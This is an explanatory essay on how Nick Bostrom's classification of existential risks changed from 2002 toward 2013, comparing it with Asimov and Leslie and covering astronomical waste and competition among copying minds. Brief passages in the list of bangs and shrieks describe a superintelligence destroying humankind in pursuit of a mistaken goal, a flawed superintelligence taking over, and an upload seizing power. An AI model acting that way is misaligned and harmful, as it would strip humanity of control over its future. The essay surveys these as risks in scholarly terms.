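# How Nick Bostrom's Classification of Existential Risks Changed from 2002 to 2013

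## What an existential risk is, and how such dangers were sorted before 2002

An existential risk is a danger that threatens to end the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently spoil its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *Existential Risks* (2002) and sorted the dangers into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In 2013 he replaced those four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He meant both classifications to cover every way the long-term future could go irreparably wrong, but he placed some dangers, including artificial intelligence, differently in the second.

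### Extinction, ruin and recovery

Bostrom began from the size of the group that a danger threatens, which he called its scope, and from how badly it would hurt each member, which he called its intensity. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is "endurable" if people can recover from the damage or find some way to cope, and "terminal" if the damage kills them or cripples their chances of the life they hoped for. Crossing the two gives six boxes:

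| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risks |

Bostrom added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. The boxes sort dangers by how far they reach and whether anyone recovers. Genocide therefore falls outside the box for existential risks, because it is terminal for a whole people but not for all of humanity.

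Bostrom formally defines an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its ...". Earth-originating intelligent life means humans and any intelligent successors that may arise here. Because the definition includes curtailed potential, a danger can be an existential risk even if it would kill nobody.

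An asteroid several kilometres across is an existential risk because it could kill everyone. Bostrom also counts a fundamentalist world government that halts technological progress and has surveillance and mind control good enough to put down any revolt for ever. The species might live on for a million years under such a government, but people would have lost nearly everything they might have become. A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible and global, but it is not an existential risk because humanity could eventually recover. He said the same of a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, which differs from the world government mainly in how long it lasts.

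The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "permanently", which is hard to apply because someone living in the middle of a dark age cannot check whether it will end. The definition also leaves open how much loss is "drastic" and what the potential is for, and Bostrom's two classifications differ on these questions.

In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2024 chapter that first appeared as a paper in 2018, Avin, Wintle and colleagues use the broader term "global catastrophic risk" for the risk of a disaster that could, in severe cases, kill a significant portion of the human population. A plague that killed a third of humanity would count. Whether it was also an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors and their descendants did afterwards.

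Something can also be an existential risk even if it later turns out that the catastrophe could not have happened. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because the probability of disaster was above zero given what people knew then, and people can only act on what they know.

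Many of the dangers that concerned Bostrom involved technology that did not exist in 2002, and he repeatedly used certain terms for what it might produce. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in practically every field. An *upload* is a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer, which emulates the computations that the neurons carried out. Bostrom wrote that if the transfer succeeded, the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness would survive. The upload could then run faster than any brain, or streamline its own design, and each smarter version might be better at designing the next.

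A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom's examples were a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence, and he allowed for a great variety of independent groups and individuals under it. A despot could also head one. A singleton is therefore not a catastrophe in itself, but its mistakes are more dangerous because no rival power remains to undo them.

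### What a classification is for

A classification of disasters should cover every case, put each case in only one class, and help people decide what to do. A scheme can meet one of these requirements but not another.

Gaps and overlaps between categories matter partly because they can distort estimates of humanity's chances. Bostrom described a direct way to estimate those chances by adding up the probabilities of each kind of failure and subtracting the total from one.

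P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The result is correct only if the classes leave nothing out and do not overlap. Suppose war has a 10 per cent chance of ruining the future, an engineered plague has another 10 per cent, and nothing else could ruin it. The chance of success is then 80 per cent. Leaving out the plague would give 90 per cent, and counting it twice, once as a disease and once as an accident of biotechnology, would give 70.

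Usefulness is harder to define, because people use classifications for different purposes. A scheme that suits an official trying to prevent disasters will seldom suit someone who has to choose which of two dangers to spend a limited budget on. The official needs dangers sorted by cause, since telescopes help against asteroids but not germs. The person choosing between dangers needs to know how bad each outcome would be and whether anyone could reverse it.

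### Asimov's five classes

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov sorted catastrophes into five classes by the size of what they destroy, from the universe down to human civilization, in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1981, first published in 1979). The definitions here follow the Kirkus Reviews notice of the first edition, and the examples come from the book's chapter headings.

| Class | What ends | Examples |
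|---|---|---|
| First | life anywhere in the universe | rising entropy, a contracting universe |
| Second | the solar system | collisions with the Sun, the Sun's death |
| Third | the Earth | asteroids, glaciation, loss of the magnetic field |
| Fourth | the human race | infectious disease, war, nonhuman intelligence |
| Fifth | civilization, with a few survivors | exhausted metals and energy, pollution, population, computers |

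The ranking handles overlap well because each event can be classified by the largest thing it destroys. An event that ends the universe, for example, also ends the Earth and everyone on it. War is harder to place. Kirkus Reviews put thermonuclear war in the fourth class but also listed war among the causes of the fifth. The two classes differ in whether anyone survives, which nobody can know before the war.

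Asimov's classes also sort dangers by urgency, though mostly by accident. The likeliest disasters in the top three classes were a long way off: billions of years for a collapsing universe, seven billion for the Sun's swelling into a red giant, and several thousand for a new ice age or a great melting. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary, the dangers that called for immediate action were thermonuclear war and the many problems of the fifth class. A reader could get a rough order of priority from this, but hardly a plan for dealing with the dangers.

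Asimov's scheme falls short in its coverage. His fifth class includes survival in ruins, with people living "nasty, brutish, short-lived existences" after civilization has gone. But it does not distinguish futures in which the survivors' descendants rebuild within a thousand years from those in which they never do. Only the latter are existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense.

Asimov also had no class for people who keep their cities, machines and laboratories but still lose their future, as they would under the unshakeable world government. He classified dangers by their destruction, and a permanent tyranny need not cause any physical damage. Ayres (2021), in the *Introduction* to *The History and Future of Technology*, describes the five classes as ways in which human life might end. That description is slightly too strong for the fifth class, but it reflects the limits of Asimov's scheme.

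### Leslie's list of threats

The philosopher John Leslie, of the University of Guelph in Canada, asked instead where the threats come from and whether people had noticed them. Leslie, in *The End of the World*, a survey that appeared in 1996, collected more than two dozen. Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, printed the list in his review, Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). It has these groups:

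- Well-recognised risks: nuclear, biological and chemical warfare; loss of the ozone layer; the greenhouse effect; pollution; disease.
- Natural disasters that often go unrecognised: volcanoes; asteroids and comets; an ice age brought on by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other great explosions in space; the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown.
- Man-made disasters that often go unrecognised: unwillingness to rear children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology, meaning machinery at the scale of molecules; computers; the failure of some other technology that people cannot live without; a new big bang in a laboratory; a phase transition, in which empty space itself changes state and destroys everything in its path; extraterrestrials; something unknown.
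- Risks from philosophy: threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism, which puts the reduction of suffering above everything else; and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

This list of causes is very thorough, and its two entries for "something unknown" make it formally complete, but it is much less good at separating cases. In *The end is nigh*, an article published the month before the book, Leslie (1996) explained that genetic engineering had made biological warfare so threatening, so an engineered plague belongs under two headings. He also worried about the computers that control nuclear weapons, and a war they started by mistake would also fit under two headings. Nuclear war would fit under a third as well, because an arms race is a textbook prisoner's dilemma. The list also oddly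 includes extraterrestrials among man-made disasters.

Another drawback of sorting threats by recognition is that a threat changes group as soon as enough people hear about it, even if the threat itself has not changed.

In a review, Bracewell complained that Leslie never combined his separate probabilities into a total, as any actuary would. Leslie said this was because the total risk could not exceed 100 per cent. Simply adding the probabilities would have been unreliable anyway, because the risks on his list overlap so much.

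Leslie did offer overall figures, and the way he reached them shows what he was counting. In his article he first put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, then raised it to 40 on the strength of the "doomsday argument", an idea of the cosmologist Brandon Carter. (The book was a little more cheerful: Bracewell quotes a chance of survival "perhaps as high as 70 per cent".)

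The argument starts from the premise that roughly one in ten of all humans ever born is alive today. If humankind dies out soon, being alive today is quite ordinary. If it goes on to colonise the galaxy, people alive today may be among the earliest ten-millionth of all humans, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. Leslie concluded that everyone should consider an early end more likely than they otherwise would. Bostrom thought that the argument might be sound in theory but that the real world fails to meet some of its conditions.

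The doomsday argument concerns only how many people will ever live, not how they live. By that measure, humanity would survive even if billions of people lived under an everlasting tyranny. The rest of the book, subtitled *The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*, has the same focus, and none of Leslie's groups of dangers covers a future in which people survive but lose their prospects.

Leslie reported that some artificial intelligence researchers thought it might be a good thing if computers replaced all human beings, since the computers could be smarter, happier and longer-lived. He doubted that computers would ever be truly conscious, however smart they were, and so doubted that their lives would be worth living. Leslie listed this case as human extinction. It is harder to classify under Bostrom's definition, because intelligent life originating on Earth would survive. Whether the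 replacement was a catastrophe would then depend on what the successors were like, and neither Leslie's groups nor Asimov's ranking has a category for that.

### The 2002 paper and the Oxford institute

Bostrom cited Leslie's book repeatedly and thanked Leslie for comments. Most of the individual threats in Bostrom's paper were already on Leslie's list, but unlike Leslie, he sorted them by what each would leave behind.

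Bostrom first presented the material in April 2001 in Palo Alto, California, to a special-interest group at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a short post on the institute's website, he called the written version a "beefed-up" form of the talk, asked for comments, and wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute. He said he had paid particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. The audience may have influenced that emphasis, which remained in the published version, where deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first in the list of ways to go extinct.

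Bostrom, then in the philosophy department at Yale, published the paper in March 2002 in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

Bostrom published the 2013 classification while directing the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre he founded in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in November 2005. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024, after what its staff described as growing administrative obstacles within the faculty.

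## The 2002 scheme: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's grid classes risks that are both global and terminal as existential. "Terminal" covers more than death. Bostrom counted permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison as terminal for an individual, and permanent enslavement as well as genocide as terminal for a whole people.

In *A New Typology of Risks*, the existential-risk scholar Torres (2015) objected to Bostrom's use of "terminal". The word looks like the opposite of "endurable", yet people could live through some of the outcomes Bostrom called terminal. Torres was discussing a 2008 version of the grid, but the objection applies equally to the original. Torres wanted to keep "terminal" for outcomes that leave nobody alive. That would be tidier, but it would put everlasting tyranny in the same column as a recession, even though Torres accepted that such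 a tyranny could rule out worthwhile lives as effectively as annihilation would.

### The objection about genocide

*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes the grid as callous, arguing that Bostrom defines existential risk so narrowly that genocide, mass enslavement and world war all fall into a lesser category. It quotes his remark that even history's worst disasters were, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

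The chapter also argues that genocide meets Bostrom's own definition, because its perpetrators want to remove some ways of being human from the world for good, which would permanently limit what humanity could become. Here it relies on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself".

Part of this objection rests on a misreading. The chapter takes Bostrom's words about "endurable global risks" as a judgement on the suffering of oppressed peoples. He wrote them about a conventional world war and a ten-year Reich, and added in the next sentence that such events could be a local *terminal* risk for persecuted ethnic groups. He also classed genocide as terminal, citing the destruction of several Native American nations, so it differs from an existential risk only in scope. Similarly, he thought a small nuclear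 war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities hit, but not for humankind.

The remark about ripples is harder to defend. Bostrom meant partly that no disaster so far had settled the long-term fate of the species, which seems right. But he also claimed, without offering evidence, that none had significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness.

The argument from the definition depends on the word "drastically". When a people dies, whatever its descendants would have done is permanently lost, but the rest of humanity may still have most of its prospects. Bostrom did not consider that a drastic loss for all intelligent life, but the chapter does. A genocidal regime that ruled the whole world forever would qualify under both views even if it did not kill everyone, so the chapter is wrong to claim that only an event with no survivors could qualify.

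*Endgame Philosophy* is more convincing when it argues that existential-risk researchers ignore the scholarship on genocide, a criticism that holds whichever category genocide belongs in. A search in March 2020 found 7,166 papers on genocide in a database that held 100 on human extinction.

### The four classes

Bostrom divided existential risks at posthumanity, by which he meant a society of people whom technology has greatly enhanced, with far more intellectual and physical ability and far longer lives. His four classes are:

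| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a "relatively sudden disaster", through an accident or a deliberate act of destruction. |
| Crunch | Human life continues in some form, but something permanently thwarts humankind's potential to develop into posthumanity. |
| Shriek | Humankind attains some form of posthumanity, but only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". |
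| Whimper | A posthuman civilization arises but evolves, "gradually but irrevocably", until the things we value either vanish completely or survive to a minuscule degree of what it could have achieved. |

The names come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" (1925), which says the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper", and from the philosopher John Earman's 1995 book *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks*. Callender (1998), in a review for the *Philosophical Review*, describes the book as a study of the oddities that Einstein's general theory of relativity permits, such as time travel and singularities, where spacetime breaks down. Bostrom used the words without their meanings in physics. "Bang" and "whimper" at least suggest something sudden and something slow, but "shriek" doesn't suggest its meaning in his scheme, a posthuman world with most of the good missing. *Endgame Philosophy*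 asks why he chose these metaphors and whether other categories were available. The question is reasonable because Bostrom never argued that the four classes cover everything.

The classes differ mainly in whether people have become posthuman and whether the loss comes suddenly or gradually, although Bostrom did not derive them from a set of questions. Whether anyone survives also matters, because it separates bangs from crunches.

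| | Sudden loss | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before posthumanity | Bang if nobody survives; crunch if people do | Crunch if people survive; **no class if they die out** |
| After posthumanity | Bang if nobody survives; shriek if posthumanity is narrow from the start | Whimper |

Bangs appear in both rows because their definition does not mention posthumanity. Bostrom wrote that if aliens destroyed a posthuman civilization spread across galaxies, it would be a whimper "rather than a bang" because the destruction would take so long. Presumably a quick destruction would have been a bang, even though the civilization was posthuman.

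The table has no class for slow extinction. Suppose that birth rates fall everywhere and never recover, and the last people die of old age a few centuries from now. This would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life, so it meets the definition of an existential risk, but it fits none of the four classes. It is not a bang because it is not sudden, and it is not a crunch because human life does not continue. Shrieks and whimpers both require posthumanity, which never arrived.

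Bostrom had considered "gradual loss of human fertility" but left it off his list of bangs because he thought it too unlikely, not because it was too slow. He also thought it unlikely that everyone would choose to stop having children, as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hopes.

The scheme has no place for survivors of a collapsed civilization who dwindle for a hundred thousand years before dying out, even if "relatively sudden" is stretched to cover a few centuries, which is short compared with the age of the species. If Bostrom was right about the probabilities, this omission would hardly affect an estimate of humanity's chances. Bostrom (2013) closed the gap in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* by putting extinction at any speed into one class, provided that it comes before technological maturity, the point at which productivity and control over nature approach their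 maximum.

### The twenty-three entries

Bostrom listed 23 entries under the four headings, including a catch-all for something unforeseen under each. He put them in a rough order of probability and offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim. There are eleven bangs, starting with the one he thought most likely to end intelligent life:

1. **Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology.** Someone releases self-replicating robots the size of bacteria, which eat the biosphere, poison it or block out the sun. Bostrom expected the weapon to be easier to build than a defence, and hard to regulate because it needs no rare isotopes or large factories.
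2. **Nuclear holocaust.** Nobody could be sure that an all-out war would leave survivors, partly because scientists knew too little about its effects on the climate. Future arms races could also produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War.
3. **The end of a simulation.** If humans are living inside a computer simulation, whoever runs it could shut it down.
4. **Badly programmed superintelligence,** which destroys humankind in pursuit of a mistaken goal.
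5. **A genetically engineered germ.** Australian researchers had tried to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox with 100 per cent mortality. Even among vaccinated mice it killed half.
6. **Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or "grey goo".** Engineers could prevent this, for example by making the robots depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, so Bostrom worried less about accidents than about malice.
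7. **Something unforeseen.**
8. **Physics disasters.** A particle accelerator might trigger the decay of empty space, or create a small black hole that consumes the Earth. Collisions between cosmic rays already reach far higher energy densities, which is reassuring.
9. **Naturally occurring disease.** Travel, trade in food and city life all help a new infection to spread.
10. **Asteroid or comet impact.** A body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, but extinction would probably take one of three to ten kilometres.
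11. **Runaway global warming,** in which warming feeds on itself, as it may have done on Venus.

The catch-all for dangers nobody had yet imagined comes seventh, which means Bostrom thought they were more likely to end intelligent life than asteroids, natural disease, physics experiments or a runaway greenhouse effect. This ranking fits his belief that new technology is the main source of danger. He left out supervolcanoes, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and air pollution because he thought them too unlikely to kill everyone.

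Bostrom ranked each danger by its chance of causing extinction, not by its chance of happening, so a very likely pandemic can rank low if it is very unlikely to kill everyone. In light of the coronavirus, *Endgame Philosophy* finds it "curious" that natural pandemics and extreme warming rank so low, though the chapter grants that he would have considered the current concerns catastrophic but not existential.

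Crunches often begin as disasters that failed to be bangs. If some people survive a nuclear war, their future depends on whether civilization comes back. The first of Bostrom's five crunches is *resource depletion or ecological destruction*, because survivors might lack the easily reached coal, oil and minerals that their ancestors had used to build an industrial society. (Good records of the old technology would help them.)

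His next crunch is a *misguided world government*, or any other "static social equilibrium" that permanently stops progress. He gives Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example and notes that progress has halted or reversed in many places.

The third is *"dysgenic" pressures*, the speculation that people with less intellectual talent might have more children until the species could no longer sustain an advanced civilization. Bostrom largely dismissed this risk, arguing that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, that parents would soon be able to choose some of their children's genes, and that natural selection works too slowly to matter before other developments overtake it. The list ends with *technological arrest*, in which becoming posthuman proves too difficult, and the catch-all.

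In all four shrieks, somebody or something restricts what a posthuman world can become. In the first, one *upload* improves its own mind so quickly that it reaches superhuman intelligence while everyone else remains at roughly human level. It could then invent whatever technology it needed and stop anyone else from uploading, and the world would reflect one egoist's preferences. The others are a *flawed superintelligence* that takes over, a *repressive totalitarian global regime* that allows only a small part of the good a posthuman world could contain, and something unforeseen.

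The most important of the three whimpers is the *erosion of humanity's potential or core values* through evolutionary competition. The second is being killed by an *extraterrestrial civilization*, and the third is again the catch-all. Bostrom's definition fits the second badly, since a civilization that loses a war has not necessarily evolved in a bad direction. He excluded the universe's eventual running down, because a civilization that lasted until then would have realized much of its potential.

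The classes describe outcomes, so a single cause can appear in several of them. A tyrannical world government is a crunch if it prevents posthumanity and a shriek if it governs a posthuman world. The probability of tyranny can be divided between the two classes without double counting. For example, if permanent tyranny had a 6 per cent chance of happening, crunches might account for 4 percentage points and shrieks for the other 2.

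Outcomes that follow one another are harder to classify. Suppose that civilization collapses for good, people live in a stone age for fifty thousand years, and then an asteroid kills them all. This is a crunch, because their potential was permanently thwarted while human life continued, but also a bang, because they then died suddenly. Bostrom gave no rule for such cases. Anyone adding up the probabilities would have to choose one category, most sensibly whichever came first, because humanity had already lost its future when the asteroid hit.

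### How much weight he gave each class

Bostrom gave no probability for any individual class, but he said how seriously to take them. He thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, and advised readers to keep crunches in mind without letting them dominate their thinking. He would look at crunches again if technological and economic development slowed substantially. He gave shrieks "substantial probability" and wanted strategic planning to include them.

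Of the two named whimpers, Bostrom called evolutionary erosion a weighty concern for long-term strategy. It might take a very long time, but choices in the near future could start a process that nobody could stop. He was happy to leave the other, hostile aliens, to future generations, since nobody alive could do anything about them.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and said the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time limit, so the figure is hard to compare with the estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century that he described in 2013 as fairly typical. Someone could consistently believe both, because the risk accumulates over the centuries.

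He called the 25 per cent a subjective opinion, and he did not reach it by adding up the entries. He also drew on indirect arguments that require fewer guesses about particular technologies. One starts from the fact that astronomers have seen no sign of alien civilizations. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads visibly through space must therefore be extremely improbable. This step is known as the Great Filter. It is no threat if humanity has already passed it, perhaps at the origin of life, but if it lies ahead, most civilizations destroy themselves or get stuck. Bostrom thought the evidence fitted a filter in the past, but he said that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news because it would make the early steps look easier.

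The simulation argument also affected his estimate. He argued that people who are confident they are not living in a simulation should believe either that humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman, or that almost no posthuman civilization contains individuals who run many simulations of their ancestors. This rules out some of the optimistic futures in which humanity survives.

He also suspected a "good-story bias". Films about people fighting off robots are more fun than films in which everyone suddenly dies, so audiences may come to find exciting disasters more plausible than dull ones. Correcting for this would raise the estimated probability of dull disasters. Bostrom said that he had no room to show how these considerations fitted together, so a reader cannot check how he got from them to 25 per cent. He added that even a figure of about 1 per cent would deserve very serious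 attention.

The scheme was only partly useful as a guide to action. It drew attention to disasters with survivors, and the remarks on weight gave a rough order of priority. But Bostrom mostly based his practical recommendations on the causes of the risks. He recommended more money for mapping asteroids, a public watchdog for dangerous physics experiments, and better monitoring of epidemics, which all address bangs but have little else in common. He also thought that a nanotechnology arms race and evolutionary erosion might both require a coordinated global strategy, although the first is a bang and the second a whimper.

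### What counts as desirable

A shriek falls far short of what is "possible and desirable", so identifying one requires some idea of what is desirable. *Existential risk*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, calls the class "mainly undefined" for this reason. Bostrom admitted the difficulty but said that some scenarios would be shrieks on most reasonable views. That answer works for a world run for the benefit of one selfish upload. It is less helpful for a posthuman society whose members are happy but never have children, which some people would consider a tragedy and others a good future.

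In Bostrom's example, many people alive today very much want not to die and would like the chance to become posthuman. Suppose that a large part of what makes a posthuman world desirable is that it contains as many of those people as possible. A posthuman world that arrived after nearly all of them had died would then be a shriek, because it would lack much of what was desirable. Bostrom concluded that, on this assumption, even a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years later would be a major existential risk, unless life extension made a breakthrough or many people took up cryonics, the preservation of bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them.

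He added in a note that, on the same view, the 150,000 deaths that occurred around the world every day (about 55 million a year) were already part of an ongoing and potentially existential disaster. Ageing also fits the grid awkwardly because, as Torres pointed out, it eventually kills every individual but does not end the population. Torres suspected that this was why Bostrom later added a row for effects across generations.

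The argument follows from its premise, but the premise is very demanding. It implies that one posthuman world could be a catastrophe only because it began a century later than another that was equally large, happy and free. It would also make caution harder to justify, since slowing a dangerous technology might save the species but deprive most living people of their chance of a posthuman life. Bostrom said that the premise raised a profound problem about what has value, and he left it unresolved. His classification therefore does not settle whether a long delay is a minor disappointment or one of the worst things that could happen.

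The line at posthumanity also involves a value judgement, although the definition of a crunch does not contain the word "desirable". Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to go beyond their present biology, and Bostrom had co-written *The Transhumanist FAQ* in 1999. Under his scheme, a peaceful, healthy humanity that lasted a billion years would be a crunch, the same class as a permanent stone age, if something permanently prevented lives from becoming longer or minds sharper than today's. *Endgame Philosophy* expresses astonishment that merely remaining human could count as an existential failure. It cites the cave paintings at Lascaux, which still move people, as a reason to doubt that technology is the only measure of human achievement.

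Bostrom can reply in part that, by his definition, a crunch must permanently thwart humanity's potential. People who decide against enhancement have not suffered one as long as their descendants remain free to choose otherwise. Counting technological arrest as a crunch is harder to defend. It could happen without anyone doing wrong or being unhappy, and if the technology was never possible, it is odd to say that humanity has lost the potential to develop it. Bostrom accepted this consequence anyway, writing that without technology humanity's chances of avoiding existential risks would be nil, because failing to develop a technological civilization is itself an existential disaster.

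Bostrom had a better answer for the case in which humans disappear by becoming something else. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes people evolving over millions of years into a new and better species. Anyone who equates existential risk with human extinction has to call this a catastrophe, since *Homo sapiens* would be gone. Bostrom does not, because his definition covers threats to intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species.

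## Steps toward a revision, 2003 to 2011

In 2002 Bostrom would not say whether a posthuman world that arrived eighty years late was a catastrophe. A year later he estimated how much would be lost through a delay and concluded that it was very little compared with the loss from failure. He later wrote about evolution, redrew his grid of risks and sorted humanity's possible futures into four families. All of this work contains parts of the 2013 classification.

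### Delay and failure

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with the energy that stars radiate into empty space. An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people with worthwhile lives, so each year of delay in colonizing space means that fewer such people ever live.

Bostrom estimated how many potential lives would be lost to delay in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars. Computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so one star could run about 10²⁵ simulated minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that computers could host minds, he also calculated the loss with ten billion biological humans per star, which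 was still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom argued that these numbers are a reason to put safety ahead of speed, even though they seem to support the fastest possible technological progress. Delay would lose some of the future's value, but an existential catastrophe would lose far more. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or slow down colonisation by years or decades at most. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

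He did not show how he calculated this figure, but a simple model reproduces it. In this model, a colonised universe would produce value at a steady rate v until T years from now, colonisation starts after a delay of d years, and the chance that it ever happens is p.

Expected value = p × v × (T − d)

If T is a billion years, raising p from 74 to 75 per cent makes up for a delay of about 13 million years. A one-point increase makes up for the least delay when it takes p from 99 to 100 per cent, and even that delay is 10 million years. An eighty-year delay would reduce the total by only eight millionths of 1 per cent.

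The argument works for anyone who adds up the value of lives regardless of when they are lived. Bostrom thought it would also hold with some discounting of the future and some decline in the value of each extra person, as long as a significant part of what matters can still be added up across lives.

The argument works less well for people who hold "person-affecting" views, which give priority to those who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to see space colonised, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a loss Bostrom considered comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought it unwarranted to put the chance of breakthroughs that would let some living people survive that long below about 1 per cent. People with person-affecting views who take that chance seriously have a reason to want speed as well as safety, because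 those who die before space is colonised would not benefit from it.

The 2002 remark about an eighty-year delay rested on a view of this kind. *Astronomical Waste* shows how much depends on that view, though it does not refute it. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom set the view aside and assumed for simplicity that the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person exists yet. Under that assumption, a late but otherwise excellent future is not a catastrophe.

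*Astronomical Waste* also measures potential differently from the 2002 classes. If people with ordinary bodies and lifespans spread through the supercluster and lived good lives there, but could never enhance themselves, the outcome would be a crunch under the 2002 classification because they never became posthuman. By the 2003 estimate for biological humans, they would have realized an enormous amount of value. The 2003 measure depends more on what people can do with the resources around them than on whether they are still human, which makes it much closer to the later criterion of technological maturity.

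Later writers have blurred Bostrom's distinction a little. *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, notes that authors who use the phrase usually mean the value lost by failing to expand at all. The entry suggests calling that loss "astronomical stakes" and keeping "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay.

### Competition among fast-copying minds

A civilization could colonise the universe and still waste it. Bostrom had described how this might happen in an appendix to his 2002 paper, and he developed the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). The appendix has eleven steps, which Bostrom called a suggestive narrative and not a rigorous proof. They reduce to six:

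1. Evolution produced human beings from simple replicators, but that is weak evidence that it tends towards anything valuable. Only on a planet where it produced intelligent life would anyone be there to notice.
2. Human evolution is slow because a generation takes at least fifteen years or so. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, given the resources, and could redesign themselves as soon as they saw that they were going to lose.
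3. Some activities that people value use up resources and produce nothing useful. Bostrom called these "hobbies". Minds without hobbies can spend everything on work and on growth.
4. The hobbyists therefore fall behind. If property rights are nearly perfect, they keep what they own but hold a shrinking share of the total. Otherwise they risk losing everything and dying out.
5. A society could protect its hobbyists, for example by taxing everyone else. But a society that spent nothing on them would grow faster and eventually outcompete it.
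6. The only way out may therefore be a singleton, with no rival at the top level to undercut its rules.

The fourth step allows the hobbyists to be defeated even as they grow richer. Suppose that hobbyists and non-hobbyists start with equal wealth, which grows by 1 per cent a year for the hobbyists and 2 per cent for the others. After a thousand years the hobbyists are about 21,000 times richer than when they started, but they own only about one part in 19,000 of the total wealth. Bostrom said such a case might or might not be a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost. By the standard of *Astronomical Waste* it probably would be, since almost all the available resources would go to minds that do nothing we value.

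One objection is that evolution produced play, love, music and other things that look like hobbies. Bostrom replied that play presumably helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, which makes it productive in his sense. What is productive in the future may not be something we value, and it might not even involve consciousness.

In the most disturbing case in the 2004 essay, the winners are highly productive machines that are not conscious. They might build, trade and invent better than any human being, but nobody would be there to enjoy the results. As with Leslie's unconscious computers, it is hard to call this either extinction or technological failure. The loss is entirely one of value, so a classification based only on survival and technology would leave it out.

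The case also conflicts with the word "gradually" in the 2002 definition of a whimper. Bostrom later wrote that copying an upload might take minutes or hours. A population that reproduces at that speed could lose its hobbies within perhaps a few years, and the whimper would then be nearly as sudden as a bang. The argument holds even if the process is fast, as long as it is hard to stop, and Bostrom thought it might have to be prevented from ever starting. He mentioned a related danger, a race to colonise space in which selection favours whoever spends everything on sending out more probes, burning up the resources that everyone else might have used.

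Bostrom argued only that, without a singleton, a whimper *may* follow if future competition does not happen to reward the activities we value. He did not estimate how likely that is, and a few holdouts would matter less if property rights turned out to be easier to enforce across space than he expected. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) made the more general claim that a singleton could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable among many independent powers. He added that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A bad one could produce a shriek, so creating a singleton to prevent one class of existential risk could cause another.

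### The grid gains a dimension of time

In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press. In their introduction, they added a row for transgenerational risks to the 2002 grid, whose widest scope had been "global". They now classified existential risks as transgenerational in scope and terminal in intensity.

The book's title refers to global catastrophic risks, a wider category that the Future of Humanity Institute, in a reading list, calls a "superset" of existential risks.

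One row for later generations was still too few. It did not separate damage that lasted for many generations from damage that lasted for nearly all of them. Bostrom divided the two in the later version of the grid, where "pan-generational" means affecting humanity over all, or almost all, future generations:

| | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | one original Picasso destroyed | destruction of cultural heritage | existential risks |
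| Transgenerational | one species of beetle lost | global dark age | ageing |
| Global | warming by 0.01 °C | thinning of the ozone layer | short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | congestion from one extra vehicle | recession in one country | genocide |
| Personal | loss of one hair | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |

Bostrom had also replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which covers death and a permanent, drastic reduction in quality of life. This removes much of Torres's objection that people could live through some "terminal" outcomes.

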